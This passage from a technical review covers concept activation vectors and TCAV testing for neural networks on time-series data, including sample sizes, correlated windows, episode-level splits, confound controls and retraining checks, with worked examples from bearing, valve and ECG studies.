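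Decker and colleagues trained five types of network on four datasets to distinguish healthy bearings from those with inner-ring or outer-ring damage. Two datasets came from Case Western Reserve University recordings, cut into windows of different lengths. The other two came from Paderborn University, one with artificial damage and one with damage from accelerated wear. For each fault and rotation speed, the researchers simulated 200 examples and 200 counterexamples, computed TCAV scores on 100 real recordings, and averaged the scores over ten repetitions with new simulations.

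Only DenseNet and ResNet clearly separated the simulated sets at the layer before the output. All five networks classified the Case Western recordings with high accuracy, so a network can evidently detect these faults without representing the concept in a form that a linear classifier can find. Decker and colleagues therefore warn that analysts must check that the concept is linearly separable before they trust the scores.

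On the Case Western data, DenseNet always scored higher than ResNet, although their accuracies were almost identical. The researchers prefer DenseNet because it responds more strongly to a pattern that engineers know to be relevant. On the artificial Paderborn damage, most scores were near or well below 0.5, so the researchers conclude that the networks relied on other patterns.

DenseNet scored about 0.8 for realistic outer-ring damage and much lower for realistic inner-ring damage. It also recognised 1,013 of 1,136 outer-ring windows (89%) but only 772 of 1,289 inner-ring windows (60%). The two results agree, which is encouraging, but two kinds of fault are too few to establish a pattern. If only a linear layer followed the tested layer, a score of 0.8 would just mean that eight of the ten vectors pointed in the right direction, and the 100 real recordings would add no information.

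Low scores may also have come from using simulated signals. Because both sets were simulated, the difference between simulated and real vibrations cancels out of the vector, but the same fault may correspond to a different direction in real recordings. Sonthalia and colleagues found this kind of problem in 46 image networks. The change from "two" to "three" had a consistent direction within each kind of image, such as raised fingers or handwritten digits, but they could detect a shared direction between kinds in only 47% of cases. The studies discussed here don't include a similar test for simulated and real machine signals.

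Research on large forecasting networks uses even simpler synthetic contrasts. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) subtracts the median activation for constant series from the median for sine waves, then adds the result to a network's activations to make its forecasts periodic. *EIDOS* (2026) contrasts flat series with straight ramps for "trend", and white noise with sine waves for "periodicity". Flat series and ramps differ in little except slope, but white noise and sine waves also differ in smoothness, so the "periodicity" vector should partly encode smoothness. This may not matter for producing smooth, periodic forecasts, but it would confound a test of whether a network responds to periodicity itself.

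### Edits from decomposed signals

Methods that decompose a signal into meaningful parts offer a way to edit real recordings. Küsters, Schichtel and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Explanations of Neural Network Prediction for Time Series*, developed an early method for testing how abstract features of a series affect a network. More recently, Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, split a signal into six parts:

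$$y = \text{trend} + \text{bias} + \text{scale} \times (\text{low} + \text{variance} \times \text{high}) .$$

Bias is the signal's average level, scale is its largest deviation, and variance describes how the size of the fast fluctuations changes over time. "Low" and "high" are the slow and fast fluctuations. Recombining the unchanged parts restores the original signal, so the decomposition itself adds no artifacts.

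C-SHAP replaces one or more parts of a recording, such as its trend, bias or scale, with those from training recordings and measures how the network's output changes. For networks that recognised activities from a motion sensor above the knee, bias and scale mattered most. This is plausible because the knee's angle separates sitting from standing, and the size of its movements separates walking from both. For networks that predicted the remaining life of an aircraft engine from one pressure reading, the trend mattered most.

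The method could supply edited pairs for CAVs, though it doesn't compute the CAVs itself. To build a vector for "upward drift", an analyst could decompose normal windows, raise the trend and rebuild them as concept examples, with the original windows as counterexamples. Valve signals need a different decomposition because they jump between states. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adapts C-SHAP to industrial data with separate parts for levels and peaks, after finding that a standard decomposition method couldn't represent such jumps.

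*ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) edits similar parts to find a small change that alters the network's prediction. In one example, the network classified a "walk" recording as "sit" after the search reduced the scale and shifted the bias. These edits are unsuitable for a CAV if used as they are. The search starts from the most similar training recording of another class, then looks for a version closer to the original that the network still classifies differently. The two versions in each pair therefore fall on opposite sides of the network's decision boundary, and their average difference would largely reflect the class label, as it did with the coloured bars. The analyst should decide which part to edit, and by how much, before looking at the network's output.

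ConceptCF's check for implausible signals is more directly useful. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal data, and measures how much an edit increases the reconstruction error. Across five datasets, the average increase ranged from 42% to 80% of the largest error in the training data, which means many edited signals were less typical than the originals. An analyst could use the same measure to discard edited signals that are unlike a network's training data.

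C-SHAP and ConceptCF have so far edited only one channel at a time. In a plant with 51 channels, editing one channel is enough for a drifting sensor that no controller uses, but not for a stuck valve, where an edit to the flow also requires changes to the tank level and the pump.

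## How many counterexamples to use and how to draw them from continuous recordings

Even with a sensible contrast, a CAV changes from one draw of counterexamples to the next. Labelled concept examples are usually scarce, so the easiest way to reduce this variation is to use more counterexamples.

### How fast the vector settles

Wenkmann and Garreau measure the variability of a CAV by summing the variances of its components over repeated draws. When the CAV is a difference of means and the concept examples are fixed, the earlier covariance formula implies that doubling the number $N$ of counterexamples halves this total variance.

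Logistic regression has no such simple formula, so they prove a limit theorem for it. As $N$ grows, the fitted vector's fluctuations around its limit approach a bell curve with variance proportional to 1/N. The theorem again assumes that the random examples surround the concept average, and also that they rarely have extreme activations. It further assumes that the classifier's offset shifts in a regular way as the counterexamples come to outnumber the concept examples. Because the theorem also assumes that the vector converges to a definite limit, it gives the speed of convergence but doesn't prove convergence.

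Each random example must also be an independent draw. This assumption matters more for sensor data because neighbouring windows of a recording aren't independent, unlike photographs picked at random from ImageNet.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the result on photographs, a table of personal data used to predict income, and film reviews, and also on networks that combine images with text. None of the data were time series. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors at each value, and repeated this ten times. They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/N in all four cases.

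Their fitted curves show that the variance also depends on the classifier used to compute the vectors. For one layer of an image network, the variance of the logistic regression vectors followed 7.71/N + 0.10, where N is the number of random images, so it dropped from 0.87 with 10 images to 0.13 with 300. For a support vector machine, the curve was 3.01/N + 0.49, so the variance only fell from 0.79 to 0.50 over the same range. This is probably because the usual training procedure for the support vector machine is itself random, and extra counterexamples can't remove that randomness.

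Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar gap. They kept the concept images fixed and drew 30 sets of 60 random photographs. In ResNet-50, two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.82 with their difference-of-means method and 0.40 with a support vector machine. If the variance is inversely proportional to the number of random photographs, the cosine of 0.82 should rise to about 0.95 with 240 photographs per set.

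They also looked for a minimum number of examples. They enlarged the concept set and the random set together in three image networks and recorded how accurately the CAV separated the two. Accuracy remained high above 60 examples, so they recommend at least 60 per concept. This is a useful starting point for images, but it is based on accuracy, and a CAV can separate two sets well while its direction still varies. Because both sets grew together, the experiment doesn't show whether 60 counterexamples would be enough for a smaller concept set.

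When the concept and counterexample sets differ greatly in size, overall accuracy is misleading. With 50 concept examples and 5,000 counterexamples, a classifier that labels every example a counterexample is 99% accurate. Averaging the accuracies on the two sets corrects for the imbalance and gives this classifier 50%.

### Why the score can stay unstable

A steadier vector doesn't always give a steadier TCAV score, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose the true sensitivity for one input is $\mu$, and its estimate from $N$ examples has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, 400 examples give the right sign about 98% of the time. If $\mu$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, the same reliability takes 40,000 examples. If $\mu$ is zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many examples are used.

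Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs "borderline points" and say they are the reason the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as $N$ grew in their experiments. The level at which it stopped differed greatly between methods. In one layer of the income network, the fitted curves imply that scores for "male" still had a standard deviation of about 0.32 with a support vector machine and 300 random examples. With a difference of means, it was about 0.08 and still falling.

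They recommend computing a difference of means with as many random examples as possible in one run if the analyst needs a stable direction. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second recommendation. Smaller runs give noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a vector trained on 2,000 examples has the right sign 98% of the time, while each of twenty vectors trained on 100 examples has it only 67% of the time. If a linear layer follows and the true effect is positive, using the twenty smaller runs lowers the expected score from 0.98 to 0.67, although it also lowers the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.10. A reader who saw 0.67 might think the concept had a weak or inconsistent effect.

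Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the examples for one vector and replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth function:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left( \kappa \, \frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i} \right) .$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, $\tau_i$ is the standard error of the sensitivity $S(x_i)$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply it rises. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

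The five zebra photographs from the first section had sensitivities of 0.4, 1.3, 0.7, −0.2 and 0.05. If each has a standard error of 0.2 and $\kappa$ is 1, the smooth score is 0.75. Changing the last sensitivity to −0.05 lowers the smooth score to 0.71, while the ordinary score drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior expectation either way. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same expected score as averaging $s$ separate runs, and for a concept with no effect, the variance is about a third lower than that of the averaged runs. In tests on bird photographs, the smooth scores ranked concepts almost exactly as the older scores did, so their advantage is in how they express uncertainty. However, they are reliable only if the standard errors are accurate, and overlapping windows can make the standard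 errors far too small.

### Three thousand windows from one hour

A sensor that takes one reading per second produces 3,600 readings in an hour. Cutting them into 60-second windows that start one second apart gives 3,541 windows, but at most 60 that don't overlap. If a valve was stuck for that whole hour, all 3,541 windows show the same episode.

Neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 readings. If we assume for simplicity that the readings are independent and a layer averages each window, the correlation between two windows $k$ seconds apart is $1 - k/60$. The 3,541 windows then determine the overall average about as precisely as 59 independent ones, so the overlap adds almost no precision.

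Real readings also depend on earlier readings, so even separate windows can be alike. Stan's *effective sample size*, a page of documentation for statistical software, defines this quantity as the number of independent samples that would give an estimate of the same precision. If the correlation between neighbours is $\rho$ and fades steadily with distance, it is approximately

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \, \frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho} .$$

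For 1,000 windows with a correlation of 0.95, this gives 1,000 × 0.05 / 1.95, or about 26. The documentation of NCL, a language for analysing climate data, gives a similar example in which 200 values with a correlation of 0.70 count as 34.

The analyst should measure $\rho$ on the activations, for example on their positions along the CAV, because a layer may smooth or sharpen the signal. Most of the windows can be dropped. Keeping every twentieth of the 1,000 leaves 50, which still carry about as much information as 24 independent windows.

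Ignoring this dependence makes α-TCAV overconfident. If the calculation treats 1,000 windows as independent when they carry only as much information as 26 independent windows, the standard errors are too small by a factor of 6.2. A sensitivity that is half a standard error above zero then appears to be 3.1 standard errors above zero, and the calculated probability that it is positive rises from 0.69 to 0.999.

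Overlapping windows can add information. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) compared two classifiers on motion recordings from phones and wearable sensors. Overlapping the test windows by 75% gave nearly four times as many windows, and 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about which classifier was more accurate. Shifting a window can change a classifier's answer, so overlapping windows add more information about accuracy than about an average.

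### Sampling by episode, machine or patient

Windows from one episode share more than readings. They come from the same valve, on the same day, with the same operator and weather. If $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between episodes and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between independent windows of one episode, the average over $E$ episodes with $k$ windows each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{E k} .$$

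More windows per episode reduce only the second term. With both variances equal to 0.5, and the windows generously treated as independent within each episode, the results are:

| Episodes | Windows per episode | Total windows | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,541 | 3,541 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.010 |

A hundred windows from 20 episodes thus give a far more precise average than 3,541 windows from one. The same applies to counterexamples, with separate stretches of normal operation, such as one tank cycle or one run between restarts, in place of episodes. The analyst should choose the stretches first, within any quotas for operating regimes, and then take a few windows from each. Drawing from a single pool of all windows would give a ten-hour stretch about 20 times the weight of a half-hour one.

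The right unit to count depends on the claim. It is the episode for a claim about future faults in one plant, the pump for a claim about a type of pump, and the patient for a claim about patients, regardless of how many hours of recordings each one contributes.

Shi and colleagues compared two classifiers on several datasets, including one with 41,938 overlapping windows from 22 people. For that dataset, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −0.4 to +0.5 percentage points for the existing recordings, but from −4.6 to +4.7 points for new people. The same problem arises with CAVs whenever an analyst generalises from a few people to many.

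### Splitting the data by the same unit

The accuracy of a CAV's classifier means little if the test windows are near-copies of the training windows. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise positions in two mines from phone readings of the magnetic field. Their longest windows held 700 readings, so windows that started one reading apart shared 99.86% of their data. On a scale from 0 to 1, random splits overstated performance by 0.14 for a phone absent from training and by 0.41 for a person absent from training.

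Several methods keep shared readings out of the test set. *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on computer network intrusions, starts each window where the last one ended, so no reading appears twice. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) cuts recordings of failing machines into long blocks before windowing them, and keeps all windows from a block on the same side of the split. The second approach is safer, because adjacent windows can be very similar even when they share no readings.

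Two blocks of one episode still show the same fault, so fitting the vector on one and testing it on the other can't support a claim about new faults. Each episode should stay whole on one side of the split. With five episodes of a stuck valve, the analyst fits the vector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each has served as the test. The normal stretches should be split the same way.

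Even a correct split can't fix a dataset in which each class has its own recording session, because it can't remove the date problem described for SWaT. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) concludes that only recordings with several classes in one session could confirm results from such a dataset.

### Resampling whole blocks

Repeating the TCAV test can't reveal a problem that every run shares, as in the earlier example of a valve that stuck only in winter. Drawing new windows from the same recording doesn't avoid this, because every run still samples the same episodes.

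In simulations by Shi and colleagues, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 16.9% when it treated windows with 75% overlap as independent. For claims about new people, the false-positive rate was 72.4%. Correcting for dependence within each recording only reduced it to 66.2%, while comparing one average per person reduced it to 5.5%.

However, a test with few independent units misses many real effects. In another simulation, where the true difference between classifiers was 2 percentage points, the per-person test detected it only 14% of the time because the data contained so little information about new people.

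For a CAV, the analyst can apply this principle with a block bootstrap:

1. Draw as many concept episodes as there are, with replacement, and take all the selected windows from each.
2. Do the same with the stretches of normal operation.
3. Fit a new vector and compute its TCAV score.
4. Repeat several hundred times and report the spread of the scores.

If a stretch of normal operation is very long, the analyst can divide it into blocks that are much longer than the time over which the plant's readings stay correlated. If the correlation between neighbouring time steps is 0.95, it falls to 0.05 after about 58 steps, so a block should last several hundred steps. In a plant with slow cycles, a block should cover at least one full cycle.

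Unlike the original test, this procedure also varies the concept examples, so it needs a reasonable number of episodes. Three episodes allow only ten different selections. A single episode allows only one, and the concept examples then add nothing to the spread because the data contain no information about how other episodes would differ. Shi and colleagues caution that such intervals have limited reliability even with 22 people.

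### What more counterexamples can't fix

The covariance formula given earlier for a difference of means has one term for each set, so adding counterexamples shrinks only the counterexample term. Schnoor and colleagues note that with unlimited counterexamples, the remaining variance depends only on the concept examples. If both sets scatter equally, five concept episodes and 50 normal stretches give a variance proportional to 1/5 + 1/50 = 0.22. Increasing the normal stretches to 5,000 lowers this only to 0.20, while adding five concept episodes instead lowers it to 0.12.

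About ten times as many normal stretches as concept episodes is therefore usually enough, because adding more normal stretches can reduce the variance by at most another 9%. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed in all four kinds of data that adding concept examples also makes the vector more stable, but they point out that a larger set of examples can still represent the concept poorly.

More counterexamples don't correct a poor contrast either. In the earlier valve example, extra windows from pooled normal operation would make the estimate of the vector more precise, but the vector would still include the unwanted load.

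Schnoor and colleagues saw this effect in their bird photographs. An attribute such as a certain wing colour is more common in some species than in others, so a vector that contrasts all birds that have the attribute with all birds that lack it partly represents species. They compared that vector's scores with those from a reference vector that averages the contrasts within each species. As the number of examples rose from 40 to 400, the variance of every score fell, but the error of some smoothed scores relative to the reference rose slightly. The systematic difference between the two vectors became easier to see as the random noise decreased.

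A report on a CAV should give the numbers of concept episodes, normal stretches, and machines or patients, along with the window length, the step between windows, and the unit used for splitting and resampling. This is often difficult with existing datasets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for classifying time series. The test data were not independent of the training data in 41 of them, and 65 of the 128 lacked the information needed to check whether the training and test data came from separate sources.

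## Checking that the vector means what its name says

Even a carefully drawn contrast set can produce a vector that represents something other than the concept. Tests for this problem range from refitting a classifier, which takes seconds, to retraining the network, which may take days. Analysts should start with the quickest tests, because a vector that fails them isn't worth testing further.

### Accuracy on held-out episodes

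A classifier with thousands of weights can find a boundary between almost any two small sets, so its accuracy on held-out episodes needs to be compared with chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, does this by shuffling the training labels while leaving the activations and test labels unchanged. Repeating this many times gives the range of accuracies that chance can produce. If the accuracy with the original labels falls inside that range, the vector is probably mostly noise.

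Windows from one episode resemble each other, so the analyst should shuffle the labels of whole episodes rather than single windows. This test needs enough episodes to be informative. Three fault episodes and three normal stretches can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. With 20 normal stretches, there are 1,771 ways to choose which three of the 23 are labeled as faults.

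A variant of this control exposes a faulty split between training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random but fixed label, which a classifier can learn only by memorising words. A linear classifier scored 97.2% at naming parts of speech, the real task, and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the activations. With sensor data, the analyst can give each episode one random label for all its windows. High test accuracy on these labels means windows from the same episodes are in both the training and test sets.

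Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, simulated activations for 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three numbers in each activation respond weakly to the fault, and for each bearing there is another number that responds strongly to that bearing alone. No classifier can exceed 90.3% accuracy using only the three fault numbers. Logistic regression exceeded this limit when tested on samples from the training bearings, because it had learned to recognise the individual bearings.

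The same thing happens to a CAV. In this simulated layer, a difference of means from two faulty and two healthy bearings would have a cosine of about 0.31 with the fault direction. With 24 of each, the cosine rises to 0.75. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025 on diagnosing bearing faults. Of the 17 that described how they split their data, none kept each bearing's data on one side of the split.

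### A vector from two sets of normal windows

A TCAV score also needs a baseline. The analyst takes normal stretches that match the fault episodes in number and length, treats them as the concept, and contrasts them with other normal stretches. Repeating this with different stretches shows how far from 0.5 a score can be when the data contain no fault. If the fault concept's score is within that range, it could have come from peculiarities of a few days or episodes.

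The usual t-test is a poor substitute for looking at the spread. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tested an image network on pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons. All of these effects were significant under the t-test. With their own method, 13% of the texture results and 5% of the colour results were significant, and none were after correcting for multiple tests.

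Their method differs from ordinary TCAV in two ways. It takes a step along the vector and measures the change in the class score, instead of using the gradient. It also shuffles the labels of the concept examples to create many meaningless vectors, then counts how many score at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. Shuffling alone was not enough, since 60% of the texture results were still significant when they kept TCAV's gradient. Nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of these significant results may have been correct.

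A made-up example shows why the two tests disagree. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.6 over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and scores from normal windows average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A Welch t-test gives $t \approx 3.7$, so the difference between the averages is clearly significant. But about 69% of the individual normal vectors score at least 0.1 above or below 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is not unusual for a vector that contains no fault.

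### Ranking unseen windows

For the next check, the analyst takes windows that were not used to fit the vector and sorts them by the dot product of their activations with the CAV. An engineer then spends an hour looking at the windows at the top and bottom of the list. Kim and colleagues did this with photographs, using cosine similarity instead of the dot product. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, and when they sorted neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women wearing them.

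Inspecting the windows that score highest on a vector can reveal confounders that nobody recorded. If the top windows for "valve stuck" all come from night shifts, or from one sensor, and the valve works normally in many of them, the vector has the wrong name. A few odd windows are less worrying, because a difference of means can point in the right direction and still rank windows imperfectly. Fluctuations in load also move windows along that direction.

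An engineer who knows how the windows are ranked may see a stuck valve wherever the ranking leads them to expect one. To avoid this, the analyst can shuffle the top ten and bottom ten windows together and ask the engineer to pick the ten in which the valve is stuck. Someone guessing would get eight or more right about 1% of the time. The engineer should see the raw channels, including the valve command and the flow, since a single channel may not show the fault.

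### A second defensible contrast set

If two contrast sets are equally reasonable, the vector's meaning shouldn't depend on which one the analyst picked. For the stuck valve, one set could come from the week before the fault and the other from the week after the repair. The analyst keeps the concept examples the same, computes a vector with each contrast set, and reports the cosine similarity between the two vectors and any sensitivities that change sign.

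The cosine needs a yardstick, because even two draws from the same set give different vectors. Let $c_{AA}$ and $c_{BB}$ be the typical cosines between two draws from set A and from set B, and $c_{AB}$ the cosine between vectors from different sets. An estimate without the sampling noise is

$$\frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_{AA} \, c_{BB}}} .$$

If vectors trained on draws from the same set have a cosine of 0.8 and vectors trained on draws from different sets have a cosine of 0.6, the corrected value is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Sampling noise therefore accounts for only part of the disagreement.

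*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a preliminary study, compared concept vectors from two collections of chest X-rays. The cosine between vectors from different collections was 0.41, compared with about 0.97 within each collection after averaging several vectors, and near 0 for random vectors. The researchers regard 0.41 as evidence that the concepts transfer between collections. It is clearly better than chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, and sampling noise explains almost none of the gap between 0.41 and 1.

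Two concept vectors can have a high cosine similarity and still give sensitivities with opposite signs. The two "striped" vectors in the first section had a cosine of 0.94, but one gave a positive sensitivity and the other a negative one. When this happens, the analyst should report both results and find out how the contrast sets differ, because either score alone would be misleading.

### Load, season and sensor identity

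Some confounders, such as the load, the date and the sensor's serial number, are easy to name in advance. The analyst can train a classifier on these alone to test whether they separate the two sets. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a language model's training data, requires this kind of control, using the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the sets. If load and date sort the windows with 90% accuracy and the CAV does so with 91%, the CAV's accuracy is little evidence that the vector means "valve stuck".

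The analyst can also build a vector for each rival, such as "high load", from normal windows alone. If $r$ is the rival vector, scaled to length one, then

$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\, r$$

is the concept vector without its load component. A sensitivity that changes sign when $v'$ replaces $v$ depended on load. The subtraction can go too far, though, because a stuck valve may itself change the load, and that part of the concept then disappears too.

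Equipment and people leave traces in the data that are harder to anticipate. In the mine experiments of Platte and colleagues, adding the phone's orientation to the magnetic readings slightly improved results when training and test windows came from the same recordings. But in one mine, it lowered median precision by 0.17 for a person absent from training, and it made results worse in all 144 matched comparisons. The model had apparently learned to rely on how people held the phone. Bearing data have a similar weakness. Vieira and colleagues point out that the Case Western recordings contain only one healthy set-up, with two bearings. A "fault" vector that uses this set-up as its contrast also encodes whatever is peculiar to those two bearings.

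Nicolson and colleagues studied concepts that overlap inside the network, which they call entangled. They created Elements, a dataset of artificial images that each contain four objects of varying shape, colour and texture, and trained networks on three versions of it. In the first, every combination was equally common, and the "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive cosine similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and no other objects were, and the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated versions of the same vector.

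Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in the first network, but "red" also scored high in the second. Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for "red" misleading because the second network made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But every red object in that network's dataset was a triangle, so the network could use red as extra evidence for triangles without making errors. Testing it on red squares would show whether it does.

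The "red" examples for the second network were also all triangles, so the overlap could come from the examples, the network, or both. If it comes from the examples, better ones, such as stuck-valve windows at low load, will fix it. But if the valve stuck only at high load in the network's training data, the network may never have learned to tell a stuck valve from high load, in which case no contrast set can separate them.

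### Position in the window

The vector can also encode where in the input the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues built separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right of an image, and tested them on the class "striped triangles on the left". The vector for stripes on the left had a high score, but the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from the scores of random vectors.

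If the valve always sticks near the end of the concept windows, the vector represents "late in the window" as well as the fault. Suppose a layer keeps one number for each quarter of the window, and a stuck valve adds 2 to the number for the quarter in which it happens. The difference of means is (0, 0, 0, 2) if the fault is always in the last quarter, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) if faults are spread evenly across the quarters.

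If a network's alarm score rises only after the tank level has responded, it may not rise for a valve that sticks in the last quarter. The network's gradient could then be (1, 1, 1, 0), which gives a sensitivity of 0 for the first vector and 1.5 for the second. The analyst who placed every fault at the end has only the first vector, and would conclude that stuck valves do not affect the score.

Nicolson and colleagues detect position by splitting the vector into the parts that belong to each region of the image and computing the length of each part. For a layer with time steps $t$ and channels $d$, the equivalent is

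$$s_t = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{t,d}^2} .$$

A vector that depends on position has large values of $s_t$ at some times and values near zero at others. The analyst should plot $s_t$ for individual vectors, because in one image network the average over 30 vectors looked uniform even though each vector was strongest in a particular region. If the layer has no time axis, as in the final state of a recurrent network, the analyst can compare the projections of windows with early faults to those of windows with late faults.

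Varying where the concept appears in the examples helps but may not be enough. In the skin-lesion network, the vector for "dark borders" favoured the top of the image. After random flipping of the example images, the classifier became more accurate, but the vector still favoured the top in some layers.

### Other layers

Analysing other layers means repeating every earlier check at each one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding a vector in one layer can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector in a later layer, for every input, only if the part of the network between them computes a linear function plus a periodic one. Ordinary networks almost certainly don't have this form, so the vectors at two layers represent somewhat different versions of a concept.

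They measure how often the scores conflict by comparing each layer's score with the average for random vectors. The consistency is $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the share of layers that score above that average. It is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight agree, and 0 if they split evenly. For eight layers whose scores fell on either side at random, it would average about 0.27.

The average consistency was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for a selection of photographic concepts and classes. The layers usually agreed, but 158 of 690 combinations for the artificial images and 13 of 96 for the photographs had a consistency below 0.5. In one network, the concept "cross" raised the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next. The shape classifiers were over 93% accurate at both layers, so an analyst who tested only one would have seen no sign of a problem.

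If results from different layers disagree, we can't say in general that the network treats the concept as evidence for the class. The disagreement doesn't prove that a vector is wrong, since the network may use different aspects of the concept at different depths.

### Retraining the network

Retraining is the most demanding check, because the analyst has to train the same network several times with different random starting weights and repeat the analysis on each copy. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) did this for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The study used 84 heart recordings, each about a day long, cut into 10-second windows. In patients it had not seen, the network ranked a fibrillation window above a window of another rhythm 97.6% of the time.

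They took three concepts from the annotations in the database: irregular spacing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and the time to the nearest change of rhythm. They tested each concept after the second, third and fourth of the network's four main blocks. For each of the nine combinations of concept and block, they made 200 draws of up to 300 concept windows and 300 comparison windows. With each draw, they also fitted a vector to two randomly labelled sets. They then used a permutation test to compare the average concept score with the average random score, correcting for testing nine combinations.

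Eight of the nine results were significant. But irregular timing and abnormal beats are both more common during fibrillation, so the vectors could have represented the class label instead of these concepts. To prevent this, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt every vector using only windows without fibrillation, which changed three of the nine results. They then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated this controlled analysis on each.

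In the table, a plus means the concept raised the fibrillation score, a minus means it lowered the score, and "n.s." means the result wasn't significant.

| Concept | Depth | All windows | Without fibrillation | Five networks (plus / minus / n.s.) | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reversed |
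| Irregular timing | Final | − | + | 3 / 0 / 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicated |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | − | − | 3 / 2 / 0 | Reversed |
| Abnormal beats | Final | n.s. | + | 4 / 0 / 1 | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change | Early | + | + | 2 / 3 / 0 | Reversed |
| Rhythm change | Middle | + | n.s. | 0 / 4 / 1 | Replicated |
| Rhythm change | Final | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reversed |

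Irregular timing is a defining feature of fibrillation, so a negative score for it at the final depth was implausible. Removing the fibrillation windows made the score positive, and no retrained copy contradicted this. Jennah and colleagues, however, don't claim that the controlled score is more accurate. The rhythm-change result at the final depth looked equally reliable in the original network, where it was highly significant before and after the control, but two of the four retrained copies gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

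Under the strict rule used for these verdicts, a result replicates only if it is significant in the same direction in all five networks, and it counts as a reversal if even one network significantly contradicts the original. All four reversals would remain if the rule required two contradictions, and two would remain if it required three. By the same rule, rhythm change at the middle depth should count as inconclusive, because it wasn't significant in the original network. The totals would then be two replications, three inconclusive results and four reversals.

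The study shows that reversals can happen but gives little idea of how often. It covers one network design, one database and five copies, and the authors warn against reading their count as a general rate. The published results for the separate copies report only directions and significance, so some reversals may involve very small effects. With 200 scores on each side and a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.06 between the averages is roughly enough for significance, so a concept that moved from 0.56 to 0.44 could count as reversed.

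The paper also gives no accuracies for the concept classifiers, so poor vectors could explain some of the disagreement. The text defines the third concept as closeness to a rhythm change, but the tables label it distance, so its sign is hard to interpret. Finally, if the part of the network after the fourth block is linear, each vector at the final depth can score only 0 or 1, which is why Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers.

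The concept method can cause some instability even when the network stays the same. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes software that finds concepts in a network without examples from an analyst. When the researchers retrained only this software on the same clinical model, matching concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.72.

Whether a reversal matters depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to understand the network now running in a plant can accept a result that holds only for that network. If the result is meant to still apply after the next retraining, or to describe how networks of this type detect stuck valves, it has to hold across several separately trained copies.

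### Why a significant t-test is not enough

The t-test described in the first section passes none of these checks by itself. For a pool of counterexamples $P$, it tests the hypothesis

$$\mathbb{E}_{N \sim P}\left[\text{TCAV score}(N)\right] = 0.5 ,$$

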